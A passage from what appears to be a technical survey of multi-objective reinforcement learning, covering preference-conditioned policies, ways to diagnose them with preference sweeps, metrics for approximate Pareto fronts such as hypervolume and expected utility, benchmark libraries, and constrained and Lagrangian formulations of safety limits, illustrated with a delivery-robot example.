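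The second change discourages the network from ignoring its preference input. For each preference $\mathbf{w}$, D3PO creates a slightly different one, $\mathbf{w}'$, and adds the penalty

$$\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w}')\big) - \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\rVert_1\right)^2$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$, the preferences (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) should lead to a divergence of 0.2. A policy can reduce the penalty by making the action probabilities differ, even in ways that don't serve the user.

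The experiments gave every method 5 million steps on simulated robots and on a building whose heating system has nine objectives: energy cost, comfort and steady power use on each of three floors. The rivals included CAPQL, PGMORL, MORL/D and C-MORL. These are average hypervolumes over five seeds, with different units in each row:

| Task | Objectives | D3PO | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
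| Hopper | 3 | 2.20 | 1.70 |
| Ant | 2 | 2.88 | 1.17 |
| Ant | 3 | 3.65 | 1.08 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 4.03 | 2.08 |
| Building | 9 | 7.77 | 6.38 |

Shorter runs of 1.5 million steps tested each part of the algorithm on Humanoid. The full version scored 3.76, compared with 2.32 without the diversity penalty and 1.50 with early weighting. In both of the weaker versions, every preference led to the same outcome. Normalising the advantages for each objective before weighting them raised the early-weighting score to 2.67, so about half of the full version's gain over early weighting comes from normalising and half from applying the limit separately. Changing the strength of the diversity penalty between 0.01 and 1 made little difference.

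D3PO still optimises a weighted sum, so it cannot aim for policies in dents of the front.

### The reward-free approach

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that prepare an agent for any reward function it might be given. Its algorithm, MORL-FB, learns two networks. The product of their outputs predicts how often the agent will visit each state under a given policy, with later visits counting less. For any reward function, multiplying each state's predicted visits by its reward and adding the results gives a Q-value.

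The backward network $\mathbf{B}$ turns a reward function into a code $\mathbf{z}$, and the forward network $\mathbf{F}$ turns the code into Q-values:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{B}(s,a)\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a)\big], \qquad Q(s,a,\mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{w}}) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{w}})\cdot\mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{w}}$$

The code for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.7 times the task code plus 0.3 times the safety code, before a final rescaling. With two objectives, exact codes would cover only a tiny part of the space of possible codes, so MORL-FB estimates each code from a small random batch of stored steps. Because the estimates differ from batch to batch, the agent trains on a wider range of rewards that are still related to the objectives. The original reward-free method draws codes entirely at random and did far worse in the tests. MORL-FB also has a training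 term that uses the actual reward vectors, and removing it lowered performance.

Chen and colleagues ran each method for 3 million steps on six robot tasks with two to five objectives, using five seeds. MORL-FB had the best or nearly the best utility and hypervolume on all six. In pairwise comparisons on 500 preferences, each other method beat MORL-FB less than half the time on every task. They ran PD-MORL without its preliminary phase, which would have needed extra data.

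In a harder test, the methods were trained on only a few preferences, either for a single objective or for all objectives equally. PD-MORL and Q-Pensieve, a method that reuses earlier versions of its Q-network, did noticeably worse across the full range of preferences, while MORL-FB's performance dropped only slightly. A network trained on a two-objective Hopper also handled versions with one or two extra objectives without retraining, because it could compute a code for the new reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs better exploration when rewards are rare.

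### CMDPI: one outcome that changes continuously

A network can learn to adjust its policy smoothly as the preference weights change only if the best trade-off also changes smoothly with them. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, smooth Chebyshev scalarisation (the softened version of the largest-shortfall rule) gives each set of positive weights exactly one best value vector, which is on the Pareto front. The paper also proves that this vector changes continuously with the weights if they all stay above a fixed minimum.

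The best value vector is unique because the sum of exponentials inside the smooth Chebyshev formula is strictly convex. If two different value vectors tied for best, their midpoint would be better than both. Some stochastic policy always achieves that midpoint, since the values of stochastic policies form a convex polytope.

For the robot, with the smoothing parameter $\mu$ set to 1 and an ideal point of (10, 10), the best choice is a mixture that follows A with probability

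$$p = w + 0.1\,\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

where $w$ is the task weight, and $p$ is capped at 0 and 1. Weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give 50%, 64% and 78%, a gentler rise than with the penalised weighted sum, which already reached 98% at 0.7.

The proof applies only if policies may act at random, so it doesn't help an owner who judges each day separately. It also shows only that the outcome changes continuously with the weights, not that it changes gradually. If the ideal point is (11, 11) and both weights are at least 0.1, the proved bound would allow a weight change of 0.01 to move the robot's outcome by about 650,000 units, even though the robot's scores range only from 0 to 10.

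The algorithm, Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration (CMDPI), repeats these steps for each preference:

1. Measure the current policy's average returns.
2. Use them to compute temporary weights, which are higher for objectives with large weighted shortfalls.
3. Improve the policy on that weighted sum, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

The gap to the best utility shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of rounds. CAPQL always pulls the policy towards random choice, which distorts the final answer. CMDPI instead pulls it towards the previous policy, so the pull fades as the policy settles. Kubo and colleagues confirmed this on a known problem with four states and 100 preferences. The weighted sum found only the corners of the front, and CAPQL could not achieve both accuracy and coverage. CMDPI covered the front evenly and accurately.

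They then trained neural networks on eight tasks with discrete actions, for 2 million steps and eight seeds each. PreCo is a method that adjusts conflicting gradients, and PCSAC uses smooth Chebyshev scalarisation but favours randomness as CAPQL does. The average ranks were (1 is best):

| Method | Hypervolume | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| PCSAC | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
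| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

CMDPI came first on hypervolume in three of the eight tasks and second or third in the rest. Its lead on average utility is too small to be reliable. On Lunar Lander, its average utility was −8.6, compared with 12.1 for the plain weighted sum. Kubo and colleagues tested only PCSAC on tasks with continuous actions, because the full update is hard to keep stable on them. Without a learned model of the environment, PCSAC tied with COLA, another recent method, for the best hypervolume rank.

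### A foundation policy for new tasks

Each of these networks learns a single task. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FP2, a model intended to apply what it has learned about trade-offs to new tasks. FP2 trains on recorded data, without acting in the environment. It starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a short sequence of states and actions, guided by the preference weights, a target return and, optionally, a phrase such as "run economically".

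FP2 learns in three stages, first from a large, uneven collection of recordings, then from only the best of them, and finally from a few examples of a new preference or task. The data cover six simulated robot tasks. Yang and colleagues withheld 30% of the recordings to test new preferences. After the second stage, FP2 had a higher hypervolume than MODULI, the previous best method, in 11 of 12 comparisons on expert recordings. Across all 36 comparisons, the median gain in hypervolume was just under 1%, and solutions were spaced about 29% more closely.

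The third stage takes 1,000 training updates. On Ant, it raised the hypervolume for the withheld preferences from 5.70 to 5.83, while a new network trained for the same number of updates reached 5.04. On Hopper, it reduced the hypervolume slightly, from 1.95 to 1.89.

In the test on new tasks, FP2 learned five robot tasks and then had 1,000 updates to adapt to the sixth. It did better than both a new network and MODULI under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much of this advantage comes from knowledge of trade-offs and how much from general practice at moving robots. All six tasks involved simulated locomotion, and the phrases came from fixed templates.

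### How conditioned policies go wrong

**Different preferences can produce the same behaviour.** In Kubo and colleagues' test on the convex Deep Sea Treasure, the weighted sum, CAPQL and PreCo all had an average utility of 2.60, with no variation between seeds and no distance between solutions. The second treasure is worth 8.2 and is three steps away, so fetching it every time gives an average utility of $(8.2 - 3)/2 = 2.6$. All three networks had apparently learned to fetch that treasure regardless of the user's preference. But identical behaviour is not always a fault. With a weighted sum and only A, B and C available, the robot should follow A for every task weight above 0.5.

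If raising an objective's weight fails to raise that objective, the network may have learned good behaviours but matched them to the wrong preferences. On one version of Hopper, FP2's second training stage raised its hypervolume from 2.01 to 2.08, but its preference alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely outcomes match the requested trade-offs, fell from 0.92 to 0.56, a change that a user would notice more than the gain in hypervolume.

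**The network gets too little training on some preferences.** If training draws preferences uniformly from all weights that add up to 1, the chance that a particular objective gets more than 90% of the weight is $0.1^{d-1}$ for $d$ objectives. That is one episode in 10 with two objectives, but one in 10,000 with five. An owner who puts nearly all the weight on safety may therefore be using the network where it has been trained least.

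Separate policies can outperform a shared network because updates for one preference can undo what the network learned for another. On the convex Deep Sea Treasure, C-MORL, which trains separate policies, reached nearly twice the hypervolume of CMDPI. A shared network can also do better, as D3PO's results show, because separate policies have to divide a fixed budget of experience.

### A preference sweep

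An engineer can look for all four faults by running the trained network on a series of preferences and recording the outcomes. The series should include the extremes and extra points near them. Each preference needs the same starting situations and enough episodes to separate real differences from chance. Keeping every episode's result also helps, because an average can hide a disastrous episode.

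The next step is to score each outcome under every preference in the sweep, not only the one that produced it. If $\mathbf{V}(\mathbf{w})$ is the outcome for preference $\mathbf{w}$, a correctly trained network satisfies

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\mathbf{w}) \ \ge\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\mathbf{w}') \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{w}'$$

If the policy fails this test, the user would have done better by asking for a different trade-off. The test doesn't require knowing the true Pareto front. If the network was trained on a different utility function, the test uses that function instead of the weighted sum.

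Here is an invented sweep for a delivery robot that could also learn policy E, worth (9, 3). The last column comes from specialists, each trained on one preference alone:

| Task weight | Outcome | Score | Best score from another row | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2, 7) | 6.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | (0, 10) | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | (9, 3) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | (8, 3) | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
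| 0.9 | (9, 3) | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.0 |

The task score is lower at a task weight of 0.7 than at 0.5, despite the higher weight. The robot is less safe at 0.1 than at 0.3, even though safety has more weight at 0.1. In both cases a different weight gives a better result, so the engineer can fix the problem without retraining by giving the network 0.5 instead of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.1.

The fault at 0.9 is harder to see. The outcome is the same as at 0.5, which suggests a collapse, but no other row scores higher. Only the specialist, which found policy A, shows that the network missed a better policy. Specialists take time to train, so an engineer might use them only at the extremes and wherever several neighbouring preferences give the same outcome.

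Training a copy of the network further on the weak preference alone can help find the cause. If the copy soon matches the specialist, the original probably had too little training on that preference, and drawing it more often should help. If the copy matches the specialist but the original still falls behind when trained on all preferences, the preferences are interfering with each other. The team may then need a larger network or a separate policy for that region of preferences, or it can stop users from selecting that region.

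The engineer should repeat the sweep on networks trained with different random seeds. A fault that recurs at the same preferences suggests a problem with the method or how it samples preferences, while one that appears at different preferences each time suggests unstable training.

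## Measuring how good an approximate front is

A training algorithm rarely finds the whole Pareto front. It returns a finite set of value vectors, and researchers compare these sets by reducing each to a few numbers. Felten, Alegre and colleagues (2023) note in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have not agreed on which numbers to use.

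### Six measures

In the formulas below, $F$ is the set of value vectors an algorithm found, with the dominated ones removed, and $Z$ is the true front or the best available substitute.

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of outcomes the set dominates. Each value vector spans a box down to a reference point, a poor outcome that the evaluator chooses. The hypervolume is the total size of the boxes, counting overlaps once:

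$$\mathrm{HV}(F, \mathbf{v}_{\text{ref}}) = \text{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v} \in F} [\mathbf{v}_{\text{ref}}, \mathbf{v}]\Big)$$

For the delivery robot and a reference point of (−1, −1), A's box measures 11 by 1 and C's measures 1 by 11. They overlap in one square unit, so together they cover 21. Adding B brings the total area to 37.

The number of non-dominated policies, $|F|$, is how many options the user gets. It can overstate how much those options differ, and it ignores how good they are, so a front of ten nearly identical policies scores higher than a front containing one policy that dominates them all.

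Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions, and lower is better. If $L_j(i)$ is the $i$-th value in the sorted list for objective $j$, and there are $d$ objectives, then

$$S(F) = \frac{1}{|F|-1} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sum_{i=1}^{|F|-1} \big(L_j(i) - L_j(i+1)\big)^2$$

Together, A and C have a sparsity of 200, and adding B reduces it to 52. But two almost identical policies in one corner of the front have a sparsity near zero, so sparsity is useful only alongside other measures.

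Inverted generational distance (IGD) measures how far the points of the true front are from the nearest solution found:

$$\mathrm{IGD}(F, Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sqrt{\sum_{\mathbf{z} \in Z} \min_{\mathbf{v} \in F} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}$$

The last two measures concern the user. Expected utility is what users get on average if each picks their favourite policy from the set. Maximum utility loss is the most that any user loses by choosing from $F$ instead of $Z$:

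$$\mathrm{EU}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v} \in F} u(\mathbf{v})\Big], \qquad \mathrm{MUL}(F, Z) = \max_{u}\Big(\max_{\mathbf{z} \in Z} u(\mathbf{z}) - \max_{\mathbf{v} \in F} u(\mathbf{v})\Big)$$

Both require an assumption about which utility functions users have. Researchers usually assume weighted sums, with all weights equally likely. The table uses that assumption and takes A, B and C as the true front:

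| Set | HV from (−1, −1) | HV from (−10, −10) | Policies | Sparsity | IGD | Expected utility | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 21 | 300 | 2 | 200 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 0 |
| A, B | 31 | 256 | 2 | 52 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 37 | 316 | 3 | 52 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |

B has no value under the utility measures because no weighted sum ranks it first. But if the users include an owner who judges a policy by the worse of its two scores, leaving B out raises the maximum loss from 0 to 4.

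Only IGD and maximum utility loss need the true front. When the true front is unknown, researchers usually pool the best vectors from all their runs and use those as $Z$. A policy that every run missed is then missing from $Z$ too. If no run had found B, the set of A and C would have a perfect IGD of zero.

Hayes and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms by the user's utility, as the last two measures do. Among the measures that make no assumption about utility, they consider the additive ε-indicator more useful than hypervolume, although the ε-indicator requires knowing the true front. It is the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that, for every point on the front, some solution in the set is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on each objective. For A and C it is 4, which is also what the cautious owner loses. Hayes and colleagues are more critical of the coverage score that Yang and colleagues used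 for envelope Q-learning, because it depends on an arbitrary tolerance for what counts as a match and because finding one solution twice can hide the absence of another.

### How the reference point changes the score

Adding B increases the hypervolume by 76% when the reference point is (−1, −1) but by only 5% when it is (−10, −10). B adds the same 16 units in both cases, the square between (0, 0) and (4, 4), but the farther reference point enlarges the area that A and C already cover. Moving the reference point can also reverse a ranking. The set of A and B has a larger hypervolume than the set of A and C when measured from (−1, −1), but a smaller one from (−10, −10).

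A set can score well and still miss the middle of the front. Each extreme policy's box extends to the reference point, so if that point is far away, the two boxes cover most of the area that a compromise policy could cover. With the reference point at (−10, −10), A and C reach 95% of the full hypervolume without a compromise policy.

The same thing happened in Deep Sea Treasure, where Shah and Jeewa's weighted sum reached 97% of the reference hypervolume with two solutions out of ten. They measured from (0, −50), a point taken from an online discussion among users of the software. With their discount factor of 0.9, the time penalties cannot add up to more than 10, so most of the measured region lies below any possible outcome. Felten and colleagues suggest dividing the lowest possible reward per step by $1-\gamma$, which gives (0, −10) here. From that point, the nearest and farthest treasures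 cover only 57% of what the full front covers.

Hypervolume can also understate an improvement. When Hayes and colleagues trained policies for a dam, one round of training almost doubled the expected utility but raised the hypervolume by only 30%.

### MO-Gymnasium and MORL-Baselines

Until 2023, researchers often wrote their own versions of the test problems and competing algorithms, so a difference in scores could come from the code rather than the algorithms. Felten, Alegre and colleagues then released two libraries to fix this.

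MO-Gymnasium contains more than 20 environments. They all use the same interface as Gymnasium, the standard library for single-objective problems, except that each step returns a vector of rewards. The maintainers raise an environment's version number whenever a change might affect results. The library supplies the true front where it is known.

MORL-Baselines contains more than ten algorithms, including Pareto Q-learning, GPI-LS, PGMORL and CAPQL, with shared code for evaluating policies and computing the six measures. Felten and colleagues also published the results and settings of ten runs per algorithm on each environment it supports. The runs took about three months of computing. Other researchers can compare a new method with these results without repeating the runs, as Felten and colleagues did for MORL/D.

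The published results are a poor guide to which algorithm is best because, as the toolkit paper warns, ten runs with little tuning are not enough. The ranking also depends on the measure. On the HalfCheetah robot, GPI-LS and GPI-PD led on hypervolume and expected utility, while PGMORL and CAPQL led on sparsity. On Hopper, PGMORL looked much better when results were plotted against minutes instead of training steps. PGMORL also builds on an older single-objective algorithm than its rivals do, which the toolkit's developers think explains much of its deficit.

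MO-Gymnasium runs its simulations on CPUs, which limits their speed. *MO-Playground* (2026) presents a set of robot tasks that run on GPUs instead.

### How papers report scores now

In a typical recent study, Kubo and colleagues tested CMDPI by comparing methods' average ranks over eight tasks, with a 95% interval for each average that reflects variation between seeds and tasks. They treated hypervolume and expected utility as the main measures and sparsity as secondary, because sparsity doesn't measure how good the solutions are.

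Averaging ranks across tasks avoids adding hypervolumes in different units, but it ignores how large the differences between methods are. A method that wins seven tasks by 1% and fails badly on the eighth still has an excellent average rank. Ranks also change when a paper adds or drops a competing method.

### Does a front hold in other environments?

All these scores describe a front in one environment. A robot that learned its trade-offs on dry floors may face different ones on wet floors. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) tested whether current algorithms can learn good fronts for many versions of an environment at once.

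Their benchmark has six domains with adjustable settings, such as gravity, friction or the layout of a maze. They trained eight algorithms with five seeds each, changing the settings at random after every episode, and tested them on a fixed set of versions of the domains, with settings at the extremes of their ranges where possible. When the agent could not observe the settings directly, it received its last two states and actions along with the current state so it could infer, for example, how slippery the floor was. The experiments took more than 1,700 days of computing.

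To compare versions fairly, they rescale each objective so that its lowest value on the best known front is 0 and its highest is 1. They then measure the hypervolume from the origin and divide it by that of the best known front, so a perfect score is 1. They calculate a second ratio from expected utility with weighted sums. These are the averages for the algorithm with the highest hypervolume ratio in each domain:

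| Domain | What varies | Best algorithm | Hypervolume ratio | Utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Gravity, wind, engines, starting position | GPI-LS | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | Body, joints, floor friction | MORL/D, adapting weights | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid | Body, joints | MORL/D | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| LavaGrid (a maze) | Layout, value of each goal | MORL/D | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | Body, floor friction | MORL/D, adapting weights | 0.29 | 0.20 |
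| Super Mario Bros. | Stage of the game | GPI-LS | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The algorithms had trained on the same range of settings, so unfamiliar conditions do not explain these low scores. Teoh and colleagues ran only one clear test of an unseen environment, using a Mario stage they had left out of training. The stage looks like a combination of three others, yet every algorithm scored close to zero on it, which suggests that they had memorised stages instead of learning to play. In one of the mazes, an agent trained on that maze alone took the best routes, while the agent trained on many mazes wandered until it came across the goals.

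One likely cause is the archive of undominated policies that many algorithms keep. Suppose the delivery robot's fast policy earns (9, 3) on a dry floor, and a careful policy earns (6, 2) on a wet one. If the algorithm compares these returns without accounting for the floor, it discards the careful policy as dominated, even if the fast one would crash on the wet floor. So the archive fills up with policies that did well in easy conditions.

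On Hopper, several of the multi-objective algorithms still beat a standard single-objective agent on that agent's own reward. The best policy for a normal floor leaned forward to run fast, while the best for a slippery floor stayed upright, which required different weights on the objectives. However, the comparison used the best result from the front in each environment, and in practice someone would have to know which weights suit the floor.

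The two ratios give different estimates of how bad the problem is, and both have flaws. Adding a constant to every return changes the utility ratio. When there are only two objectives, the two extreme policies add nothing to the hypervolume ratio, because each has the lowest value on one objective and its box therefore has no area. For the robot, a set containing only B would score 1, the maximum, while a set containing only A and C would score 0. This flaw affects HalfCheetah, Humanoid and LavaGrid, which all have two objectives.

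### A checklist for reading a published front

- Which policies does the front cover? From (−1, −1), A and C have a hypervolume of 21 as two separate policies, but their mixtures cover 71. A comparison is fair only if every method may use the same kind of policy.
- How noisy is each point? Suppose a run saves 20 policies that are all worth (4, 4), and each estimated score has a standard error of 1. The best task estimate will be about 5.9 on average, and the archive will keep the lucky ones. Hayes and colleagues recommend evaluating the chosen policies again, separately from training. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, use hypervolume gains to guide the training of language models, and they smooth these gains over time so that one lucky outcome does not count for too much.
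- Are the returns averages, or results of single episodes? Most fronts show averages, so a point at (5, 5) may stand for a policy that never has a (5, 5) day.
- Where is the reference point, and who chose it? If the paper publishes the value vectors, readers can recalculate the hypervolume from another point and see whether the ranking changes.
- What did each method get to spend? The budget includes training steps, computing time, the number of weightings and the search for good settings. In their tests on continuous robot control, Kubo and colleagues gave methods that learn a model of the environment 500,000 steps and the others 2 million, and ranked the two groups separately. Tuning is harder to check. If a team tuned its own method carefully and ran its rivals with default settings, part of the reported gain may come from the tuning.

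## Turning safety into limits and priorities

Choosing a policy from a Pareto front treats safety as one more objective to trade against the others. This works for preferences, such as when a delivery robot's owner would accept slower deliveries for a longer battery life, at whatever exchange rate the owner likes. But a rule against running into people is a requirement, and delivering more parcels does not make up for breaking it. In *Position*, a position paper on deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) advise engineers to decide whether they have a preference or a requirement before they pick an algorithm. A quantity that must stay above or below a meaningful threshold should become a constraint.

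### A limit instead of a weight

A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximise and a limit for each of the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_0^{\pi} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i^{\pi} \ge c_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

The limit $c_i$ is in the units of objective $i$, so nobody has to compare parcels with near misses.

Suppose the robot's owner asks for a safety score of at least 3. Of the three deterministic policies, B (4, 4) and C (0, 10) meet this limit and A (10, 0) does not. B delivers more than C, so B is the best choice. A limit of 0 gives A, any limit above 0 and up to 4 gives B, and any limit above 4 and up to 10 gives C. Changing the limit therefore finds the whole deterministic front, including B, which lies in the dent and which no weighted sum returns.

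The answer changes if the robot may choose its policy at random. Following A on 70% of days and C on 30% gives an average task score of 7, well above B's 4, and an average safety score of 3, which exactly meets the limit. However, the safety score is 0 on the 70% of days when the robot follows A.

### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms for constrained problems fold the limits into the reward, using a penalty weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ (a Lagrange multiplier) for each one:

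$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V_0^{\pi} + \sum_{i} \lambda_i \left(V_i^{\pi} - c_i\right)$$

With the multipliers fixed, this is a weighted sum, and any standard algorithm can maximise it. The Lagrangian method then adjusts the multipliers after each round of training:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(\hat V_i - c_i)\right)$$

Here $\hat V_i$ is the current policy's estimated value on objective $i$, and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while the policy is strictly within it.

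For the robot, with a limit of 3, A scores $10 - 3\lambda$, B scores $4 + \lambda$ and C scores $7\lambda$. A scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1 and C when it is above 1, so B is never chosen. With $\eta = 0.1$, each round of A raises the multiplier by 0.3 and each round of C lowers it by 0.7. After the first round the multiplier is 0.3, and it then goes through 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. If the agent chooses C when A and C tie at 1.0, the multiplier returns to 0.3 and the cycle repeats.

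Seven of those ten rounds use A and three use C, for an average of (7, 3). The method therefore finds the best mixture only as an average over rounds. An engineer who stops training after any round gets either a policy that breaks the limit or one that never delivers a parcel.

An owner who needs a deterministic policy can penalise only the shortfall in safety below 3. With a penalty of $k$ points per missing unit, A scores $10 - 3k$, B scores 4 and C scores 0, so any $k$ above 2 selects B. The score is no longer a weighted sum, because safety above 3 adds nothing to it. As with other non-linear scores, the agent may have to remember how much safety it has already lost that day.

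### Which limit to write

The mixture satisfies the limit as written, so the problem is how the owner worded it. "Safety of at least 3" can refer to the average over days, to every day, or to the worst days. The table compares these readings and also includes the robot from the discussion of weighted sums, which scores 9 on the task every day but knocks someone down the stairs on one day in 100.

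| Policy | Average task | Average safety | Days with safety below 3 | Average safety on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0% | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 70% A, 30% C | 7 | 3 | 70% | 0 |
| Rare disaster | 9 | 5 | 1% | −90 |

With a limit on average safety, the rare-disaster policy is the best of the five. It also meets a value-at-risk limit, under which at most 5% of days may fall below 3, because this rule limits how many days are bad but not how bad they are. The policy fails a limit on conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst days. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 paper with learning algorithms for both kinds of limit.

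An average limit is right for harm that a good day can make up for, such as electricity use or wear on the carpets. Collisions need a limit on each episode, which for this robot means choosing B. Sometimes no useful policy can keep every episode within that limit, because people step out of doorways without looking. The owner should then limit the average of the worst days, using a tail small enough that a rare disaster dominates it. The rare-disaster policy averages −90 over the worst 5% of days but would average 0 over the worst 50%, which would make it look much safer.

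To stay within a limit during an episode, an agent has to know how much of its allowance is left. One method from 2022 adds the remaining allowance to the state and makes the penalty infinite once the agent goes over the limit. A robot allowed two close passes a day could then drive normally until it had used both, and keep well clear of people for the rest of the day.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, also track the running total of violations, but for limits on long-run averages. Their penalty for a further violation grows with the total and then levels off. They prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the total violation over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. Training four times as long therefore roughly doubles the bound on the total and halves the bound on the average. In their setting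 a later surplus cancels an earlier violation, so the method suits limits on electricity use but not limits on collisions.

### A patrol that no fixed weights produce

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which fixed weights fail. An agent moves between three places. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time at $R_1$ and at least a third at $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible at $R_0$. Choosing between the two allowed moves at random with equal probability at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

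Now replace the limits with weights, so that a step at $R_0$ earns 1, a step at $R_1$ earns $\lambda_1$ and a step at $R_2$ earns $\lambda_2$:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to $R_0$ on every other step. Only half its time is left for $R_1$ and $R_2$, which need two thirds.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent settles in that place for good.
- If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same.

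The coin toss is optimal only in the last case, where standing still at $R_1$ is equally good, as in the tie between A, C and their mixtures. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal, but a constrained problem often needs a random one. When it does, the right policy can at best tie with a deterministic policy that does not solve the constrained problem.

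Lagrangian training has the same problem. In the experiments, the multiplier for $R_1$ hovered around 1, and the agent at $R_1$ switched between always leaving and always staying. The whole sequence of actions was a solution, even though none of the individual policies was. If the multipliers keep updating, the long-run averages provably meet every limit with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ is the largest gap between any single reward and its limit. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with some margin.

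Their remedy is to never stop updating. During training, the multipliers are part of the state, and the network learns the best policy for every setting of them. This is a preference-conditioned policy under another name. Once deployed, the agent:

1. starts with all multipliers at zero;
2. acts for a fixed number of steps with the current multipliers as input;
3. raises the multiplier of any objective that fell short and lowers the others;
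4. returns to step 2.

Each multiplier serves as a memory of how far behind the agent is on one requirement, which is why the method can work without random choices. An agent that repeats the fixed patrol $R_0, R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2$ forever also spends a third of its time in each place, but it has to remember where it went last.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

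The method would be a poor choice for the delivery robot because its guarantee covers only long-run averages. The robot would end up following A about seven days in ten. It would also have to keep measuring its safety score after deployment to update its multipliers.

### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue more generally for limits over fixed penalties, mostly with examples from outside reinforcement learning. Their first example minimizes $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the answer is $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87.

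With a fixed penalty $c$, the problem becomes minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. This curve is an arch, so its lowest point is at one end. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x = 0$, which uses none of the allowance and makes $\cos x$ as large as it can be. If $c$ is exactly 1, the two ends tie. No fixed penalty therefore gives $x = \pi/6$.

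The Lagrangian method found the right answer for all eight limits tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. The plain update does not converge on this problem, so it was damped by making the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one.

Ramirez and colleagues next argue that penalties take more training runs to tune, because the engineer can find out what level a penalty leads to only by training. To get a network with at least half its parameters at zero, a bisection search took seven full training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it. A constrained method can do it in one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude hit the target. The Lagrangian method hit it with 15 of the same 20 values as step sizes, and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the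 nearest penalty that met the limit. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable penalty, but their point that a wider range of values works for the step size than for the penalty is fair. The Lagrangian runs took about 5% longer in this test and under 2% longer in the sparsity test.

The most important safety argument for limits is accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, so a team could let a language model give a few unsafe answers in exchange for some helpfulness without ever stating that trade. The finished model either meets a limit or doesn't, so outsiders can check it, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to change a number that people understand. A team that trains with fixed penalties can get most of this benefit by also publishing a limit and testing the model against it.

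Ramirez and colleagues restrict their claim to requirements that are not negotiable, and they exempt penalties that apply only to violations. They also answer several objections:

- A hard limit can be artificial. Some quantities have no clear threshold, and for those they recommend penalties.
- Fixed penalties are simple and often good enough. They accept this for preferences but say that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.
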